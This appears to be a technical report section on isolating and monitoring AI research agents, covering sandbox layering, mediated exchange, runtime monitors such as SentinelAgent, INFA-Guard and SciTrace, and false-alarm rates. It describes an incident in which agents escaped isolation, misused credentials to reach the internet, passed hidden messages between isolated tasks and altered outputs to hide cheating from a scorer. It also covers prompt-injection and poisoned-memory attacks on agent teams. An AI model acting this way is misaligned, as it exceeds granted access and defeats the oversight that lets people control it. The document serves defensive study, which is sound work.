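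The third part, the ban on reaching the internet through another system, matters most because the other two would not have closed the route through Artifactory. It comes close to the path definition of isolation, but the published plan applies it to internet access and states no equivalent rule for paths between agents.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes offline environments for training and testing, and attacks on them by the company's strongest models. The attacks included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. Such attacks test isolation better than checking a configuration file does, but OpenAI designed both the defences and the attacks.

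### Why failure probabilities don't simply multiply

OpenAI argues that an agent facing several independent controls has to get past all of them at once. If three layers each fail 5% of the time, independently, all three fail together 0.0125% of the time. Real layers often share a weakness, which makes this figure far too low.

Let c be the chance that a single flaw defeats all three layers, and q the chance that each layer fails separately when there is no such flaw. Then

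P(all three fail) = c + (1 − c)q³

With c = 1% and q = 4%, each layer still fails about 5% of the time, but all three fail together about 1% of the time, 80 times the earlier figure. A fourth layer with the same weakness would barely help, because it would not change c.

The shared weakness can be a kernel, a configuration file or an administrator's password. On July 19, agents at OpenAI obtained credentials for its cloud systems and used them to create new connection points that could have exposed part of the internal network to the internet. Anyone with such credentials can change the network's boundaries without having to break through them. A laboratory can look for shared weaknesses by listing the software, host machine and administrator account that each layer depends on. Layers that share an entry are not independent. AutoResearchClaw's firewall would fail this check because it depends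 on the container.

Agents can also keep partial progress. Suppose each attempt on a layer succeeds 5% of the time. An agent that has to defeat all three layers in a single attempt needs 8,000 attempts on average. If agents can save each success and continue from there, they need an average of 20 attempts per layer, or 60 in total. OpenAI's agents saved progress by leaving credentials and working methods where others could find them. Isolating agents from each other therefore strengthens every other layer.

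### Mediated exchange

Isolation makes research harder. In one set of AutoResearchClaw experiments, 11 of the 13 invalid runs failed when the system tried to write the paper without usable results. Recurring causes included missing software packages and datasets that the sandbox could not load. Hardware can also limit isolation. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) uses a virtual machine for full isolation but a container when both the user and the agent need the graphics processor.

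Too little access also carries a risk, because missing files were what led OpenAI's agents to start their first message board. Mediated exchange is a compromise. An agent hands material to a gate, and software outside both sandboxes checks it and puts a copy in the recipient's sandbox. The agents never share storage or a live connection. The chemistry group could arrange its exchanges like this:

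- **Packages:** each sandbox receives its own read-only copy of a fixed software collection.
- **Data:** a separate program downloads datasets from approved sites and delivers them before the analysis starts.
- **Notes and measurements:** the gate accepts only records in a fixed format, like Zha and Wang's memory gate.
- **Missing items:** the agent sends a request to a person and can report the task as blocked.

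*Steerability via constraints* uses a simple gate of this kind for code, which can leave the sandbox but not return by the same route.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) pairs each agent's virtual machine with a second one that handles all the agent's network and file access. The processor keeps the two machines separate from each other and from the host computer, so even if the agent takes over its entire machine, the second one still enforces the rules, holds the passwords and keeps the log.

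On a development board that approximates the intended hardware, file performance and the delay for small messages worsened by less than 15%, but network capacity fell by 51–70%. The lower capacity would matter little for an agent that mostly exchanges text, but more for one that moves microscope images.

Airlock does not cover the misuse of services that the policy allows, such as OpenAI's agents' misuse of Artifactory. A gate therefore has to restrict what agents can do with a service, as well as which services they can contact. The gate also becomes a valuable target. If an agent took over Airlock's second machine, Airlock could no longer enforce its rules, although earlier log entries would survive.

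*Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that some security experts want stricter isolation for the most capable hacking models, whose tests may need a completely cordoned-off environment. That is reasonable when the task is to attack software and the laboratory can supply everything in advance. It would not suit the literature agent, which has to read new papers. The chemistry group could instead keep that agent online without access to unpublished data, and run the analysis agent offline once it has its packages and data.

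## Detecting and stopping abnormal behaviour while it happens

Permissions, labels and sandboxes can have gaps that nobody noticed during setup. A laboratory therefore also needs monitors, which are programs that watch running agents and raise an alert or pause a run when something looks wrong. Broken rules, unusual patterns and harmful plans each need a different check.

A rule violation is an action that a policy forbids, such as the instrument agent's attempt to use another team's tray. The enforcement point normally blocks it, but staff should still hear about repeated attempts, because an agent that keeps trying forbidden actions may find one that isn't blocked.

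A statistical anomaly is behaviour that is unusual for a particular agent or task. Suppose the chemistry group's analysis agent normally requests 20 software packages a day, and one afternoon it requests 5,000. It may be sending data out through the requests, or it may be stuck in a loop. The anomaly gives staff a reason to investigate, but they can't tell from the anomaly alone which explanation is right.

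A harmful plan can consist entirely of permitted steps. For example, an agent might look up a pathogen's genome, search for antibiotic resistance genes, and request a protein structure prediction. Biologists routinely do each of these things, but in some contexts together they could lead towards a more dangerous organism. To catch such a plan, a monitor has to judge what the steps are for.

### What a monitor can watch

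| Source | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Which tools an agent uses, with what values and in what order | What a program does after it starts |
| Messages between agents | Injected instructions, false claims and shared passwords | Messages in a channel that nobody records |
| Host and network events | New accounts, network scans, large transfers and programs that gain administrator rights | The purpose of the activity |
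| Written reasoning | What an agent intends, often before it acts | Intentions that the model does not write down |

Written reasoning is the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors with access to this text did far better than monitors with access only to actions and final answers. Models were easier to monitor when their reasoning was longer. Most of the advanced reasoning models in the study were fairly easy to monitor, though monitoring was not perfect.

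OpenAI found that agents in the 2026 breach had tried to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer by erasing or altering their outputs and message logs. The agents wrote openly about these attempts in their reasoning, and none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the records its monitors used.

This openness may not last. If developers train a model to produce innocent-looking reasoning, it may learn to leave out suspicious thoughts and act on them anyway. Some companies also don't show customers their commercial models' full reasoning, so a laboratory may have to rely on the other three sources.

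### SentinelAgent: agents, messages and paths

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines tool calls and messages in one graph. Each agent or tool is a point, and each message or tool call is an arrow labelled with its time and contents. Before the agents start, the system uses their configuration to draw every interaction they are allowed to have. It then records what they actually do.

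SentinelAgent checks this graph at three levels:

- **Agents and tools:** whether each one stays within its role and permissions.
- **Messages and calls:** whether the content includes a hostile instruction or an unauthorised change to the task.
- **Paths:** whether a chain of interactions matches a known pattern of attack.

Fixed rules check permissions, and language models judge content. A language model also drafts each system's list of attack patterns, which security experts then correct. He and colleagues decided against treating every unexpected path as an attack because this would cause too many false alarms.

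When a path matches an attack pattern, SentinelAgent rechecks the messages and calls in that path with stricter settings. If it finds a problem, it reports where the attack began and how it spread. If it finds nothing, it refers the case to security staff.

SEAgent, the label-based defence, would block any path from a web search to the chemistry group's instruments. SentinelAgent would instead check the messages along that path for signs of an injected instruction. That would let more of the ordinary work go ahead, but the model checking the messages might misjudge them.

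The researchers tried SentinelAgent on two systems. The first was an email assistant. One hostile email made the assistant send a false reply in the user's name, and another made it reveal private calendar details. Both attacks followed paths that legitimate replies also use, so SentinelAgent could not identify them by path alone. It detected them from other signs, such as an unauthorised recipient. The second system was Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents from Microsoft. There, SentinelAgent traced malicious code from a supposed request for a summary, through the orchestrator, to the agent that ran it.

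These cases show the method can work, but they do not measure how many attacks it would miss or how often it would flag normal work. The design also assumes no attacker can compromise the monitor. The graph can show only what its records capture. For example, OpenAI's agents wrote messages in folder names, which would have appeared as calls to a package service rather than as messages between agents.

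### INFA-Guard: separating attackers from the agents they mislead

An alert about a contaminated agent doesn't settle what to do with it. *INFA-GUARD*, by Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes attacking agents, which an attacker controls from the start, from infected agents, which begin by behaving correctly and then adopt the attackers' false answers. Let J be 1 if an agent's answer is sound and 0 if the attack has succeeded. Agent i is infected in round k of a discussion if it is not an attacking agent and

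J(initial answer of i) = 1, J(answer of i in round k) = 0

The distinction matters because infected agents keep spreading the false answer after the attackers are stopped. A preliminary experiment compared a defence against attacking agents alone with a defence against both attacking and infected agents. After three rounds, leaving the infected agents in place raised the attack success rate by 11% for attacks through memory and by 30% for attacks through tools.

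INFA-Guard converts the agents' messages into numbers and tracks how each agent's answers change between rounds. A neural network then estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected. An infection has to come from somewhere, so during training the network incurs a penalty for identifying an infected agent with no suspicious neighbours:

penalty = P_inf × (1 − A)² × (1 − I)²

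P_inf is the estimated probability that the agent is infected. Among the agents that send it messages, A is the highest probability of being an attacker and I is the highest probability of being infected. If P_inf is 0.8 and both A and I are 0.1, the penalty is about 0.52. If A is 0.9 instead, the penalty falls to about 0.006, because a likely attacker among the senders makes the infection plausible.

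The system replaces an attacking agent with a copy of a trusted one. It keeps an infected agent in the team, but a language model removes malicious content from that agent's answer before other agents use it.

The researchers tested teams of GPT-4o-mini agents. The table gives the share of agents with wrong or malicious outputs after three rounds. G-Safeguard is an earlier defence that looks only for attacking agents.

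| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, common-sense questions | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| Prompt injection, school mathematics | 18.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Hostile tools | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| Poisoned memory | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

Without retraining, INFA-Guard also reduced the share from 20.9% to 9.1% in teams of 20 agents and from 17.3% to 9.2% in teams of 50. AgentSafe, a competing defence, did better against tool attacks with a Qwen3 model, keeping the share to 0.3% compared with 3.7% for INFA-Guard.

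INFA-Guard's design suits agents that discuss the same question, but the chemistry group's agents have different jobs. Replacing a compromised instrument agent with a copy of the literature agent would leave no agent to run the instruments. INFA-Guard also needs at least one round of messages before it can detect anything, and by then an agent may have started a machine.

INFA-Guard's assumption about neighbours can also fail. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work alone, so a graph of their approved connections would have had no arrows between them. INFA-Guard could have discarded a correct warning about one of these agents because the graph showed no source of infection.

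### SafeScientist and its benchmark

General-purpose monitors may miss a dangerous experiment, so *SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds four safety checks into the research system itself. A prompt monitor screens the user's request, a second monitor follows the discussion between agents, a third checks tool use, and an ethics reviewer reads the finished paper.

To test the system, the researchers created SciSafetyBench, a set of 240 risky research tasks in physics, chemistry, biology, materials science, information science and medicine. The tasks are divided equally among openly malicious requests, concealed malice, accidental harm and inherently hazardous work. The benchmark also has 30 simulated scientific tools and 120 tasks that test whether agents use them safely. Each tool has limits on its settings, such as a reactor's temperature.

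| User | Safe tool calls without the monitor | Safe tool calls with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Malicious | 5.8% | 47.5% |

The monitor helped most against malicious users, but even with it, half the calls made for well-meaning users were unsafe. A laboratory would still need limits built into its equipment.

SafeScientist's overall safety score is less informative because each task it rejected automatically counted as 5 out of 5. It scored 4.83 on 20 biology tasks, compared with 2.45 for two earlier research systems, but it rejected 90% of the tasks. The tasks it accepted must therefore have averaged about 3.3, the same as a version without the prompt monitor.

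In *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) criticise SafeScientist's choice of tasks. They rate 76% of its questions at the highest of five severity levels and consider many of those scenarios infeasible. Their own benchmark has 2,400 hazardous questions spread across all five levels, plus 600 harmless ones that contain the same alarming terms. A monitor that flags every mention of a toxin would do badly on the harmless questions. They also found that deep research agents, which search for and combine sources, scored 32.3% higher on harm than standard models.

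### SciTrace: checking the whole sequence

SafeScientist checks each tool call separately, so it can approve every step of a harmful plan. Its checks also don't share warnings. For example, if the prompt monitor flags a project as possibly harmful, the tool monitor doesn't receive that warning.

*SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds two components to SafeScientist. The first is a shared record of a project's risk, from idea to paper, with five levels from "safe" to "block". The record keeps the highest level reached so far, and certain combinations of risks raise it further. The second examines each proposed tool call together with all the earlier ones. A language model judges whether the original request is harmful, whether the sequence is becoming dangerous, and whether the new call is safe by itself. SciTrace then allows, changes or blocks the call, and can suggest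 a safer alternative.

Across four models, SciTrace raised the share of safe tool calls by an average of 14.3 percentage points over SafeScientist. Tests with Qwen2.5-72B show that most of the gain came from checking sequences:

| System | Safe tool calls |
|---|---|
| SafeScientist | 78.1% |
| With the shared risk record | 79.2% |
| With the sequence check | 89.7% |
| SciTrace, with both | 92.5% |

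The researchers also collected 80 cases in which SafeScientist had approved every call but GPT-4o judged the whole sequence unsafe. SciTrace caught 63 of them (78.8%). It caught 83% in biology but only 64% in information science, where harm more often involves private data than a physical product. In the pathogen genome example, which comes from these tests, SciTrace blocked the third call and steered the agent to a harmless organism.

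That decision could be wrong in practice, because a scientist developing a new antibiotic might need the same three calls. Swaminathan and colleagues report that direct refusals rose by only 5.9 percentage points. But all the benchmark's tasks carry some risk, so the result doesn't measure how often SciTrace would obstruct ordinary research. The tests also didn't involve real instruments.

GPT-4o's judgements are another weak point. In an informal check, they correlated fairly well with human ratings in biology and chemistry (about 0.81) but less well in physics and materials science (about 0.62). The 80 cases would not have included any that GPT-4o missed. SciTrace also made each run 37–44% slower, which is acceptable for a literature review but not for controlling fast equipment.

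### The base-rate problem

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose agents make a million tool calls, ten of them harmful, and a monitor detects 99% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms and about ten correct ones.

| | Calls | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 9.9 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | About 1,000 |

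About 1,000 false alarms therefore accompany ten true ones. In general, the chance that a flagged call is harmful is

P(harmful | flagged) = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

where p is the share of calls that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. Here it is just under 1%. At five minutes per alert, staff would need about 84 hours to review them all, and they would dismiss about 99 of every 100. Given how quickly people tire of permission prompts, some of the ten would probably get through.

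Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only 0.1 true alerts. For half of the alerts to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, a hundredth of its present value. Benchmarks like SciSafetyBench contain only risky tasks, so they cannot measure a monitor's false positive rate.

### Staged checks and automatic pauses

One remedy is to check in stages. A fast program screens every call, and a slower model with more context examines only the flagged calls. If the second check keeps 95% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones, staff receive about nine true alarms and 20 false ones, which they can review in an afternoon.

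These rates must be measured on calls that the first check flagged, because those calls look more suspicious than average. A model that wrongly flags 2% of ordinary calls might wrongly flag 30% of these, leaving 300 false alarms. The two checks should therefore use different evidence. For example, one could examine network traffic and the other the agent's reasoning.

A monitor can also add up alarms over a run. Suppose the million calls come from 1,000 runs of equal length, and all ten harmful calls are in one run. Each harmless run produces one false alarm on average, so pausing at the first alarm would interrupt about 63% of them. If the monitor waited for five alarms and false alarms were independent, it would interrupt only about four harmless runs and would almost certainly stop the harmful one, but only after the agent had made about five harmful calls. In practice, false alarms tend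 to cluster in unusual projects, so the monitor would interrupt more than four harmless runs.

Tripwires, which OpenAI is adding among other new measures, give a more reliable signal. They work by deceiving the agent. For example, a laboratory could store a fake password that no legitimate task needs. Any attempt to use it would justify pausing the agent immediately.

An automatic pause gives staff time to investigate, and it can be worthwhile even when an alert is probably false. If p is now the chance that the alert is true, L the damage a pause would prevent and c the cost of an unnecessary pause, pausing is worthwhile when

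pL > (1 − p)c

If an alert has a 1% chance of being true, pausing the agent is justified when the damage prevented would be at least 99 times the harm from a needless pause. Stolen credentials easily meet this condition if the pause only delays some data analysis by ten minutes.

In a laboratory, a pause must also leave the equipment in a safe state. For the chemistry group, this means refusing new commands while the flask's temperature controller keeps running and the chromatograph finishes its current injection. Cutting the power could be more dangerous than letting the agent continue.

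### OpenAI's rules after the breach

An alert prevents harm only if it leads someone, or some program, to stop the agent. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff received a correct alert and let the run continue. The company has since expanded its monitoring of written reasoning, which had focused on its internal coding agents, to training runs and evaluations of its most advanced models. OpenAI has also set rules for the response:

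- The system aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity.
- The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment.
- If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
- Tools in development will let responders shut down evaluations by workload, type of agent or type of test. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers a page.

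The duty to pause when in doubt is the most important change. It would have required a pause in June, because the alert was true and nobody could have disproved it.

A fast agent can still do a lot in thirty minutes. On July 11, agents posted Hugging Face credentials on their message board 26 minutes after they first extracted internal data from the company's servers. If staff took the full thirty minutes each for notification and investigation, an agent could continue for an hour. Systems that hold passwords or control equipment need automatic pauses that don't require a person to act.

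Shutting down agents by type would also have helped in July. OpenAI's staff reported by July 23 that they had stopped all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack, but they later found another version and shut it down on July 29.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. It made this estimate after studying the attack and improving its ability to find the same kinds of behaviour in past runs. OpenAI gives no false positive rate with the estimate, so it is unclear how many other alerts the team would have had to check. METR's October 2026 review found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring coverage.

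### Who is responsible in a team of agents

Agents in a team could also watch one another, but each may leave safety to the others. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams achieved business goals better than single agents but followed ethical and safety goals less closely. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why and tried to fix the problem.

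In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases for an average of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

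With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only about one point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A laboratory therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

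Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm and try to fix it. Across all models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to four points when the researchers controlled for these three behaviours. Diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well for the news recommender.

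Mutual critique did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped only some models. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished system and authority to change any file, worked better. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager worked best. On the sepsis task, this combination brought teams back to the level of single agents with every model. On the news task, it closed most of the gap, though Opus 4.6 remained eight points behind.

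Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their agents were all cooperative. A safety lead might be much less effective against an attacker or against agents that persuade one another to break rules, as OpenAI's agents did.

A lead that can change any file also conflicts with least privilege, because an attacker who hijacked it would control the whole project. The chemistry group could instead let its safety lead read all the agents' work and pause a campaign. Only a chemist could restart it. Nobody has tested whether a lead with these limits would work as well.
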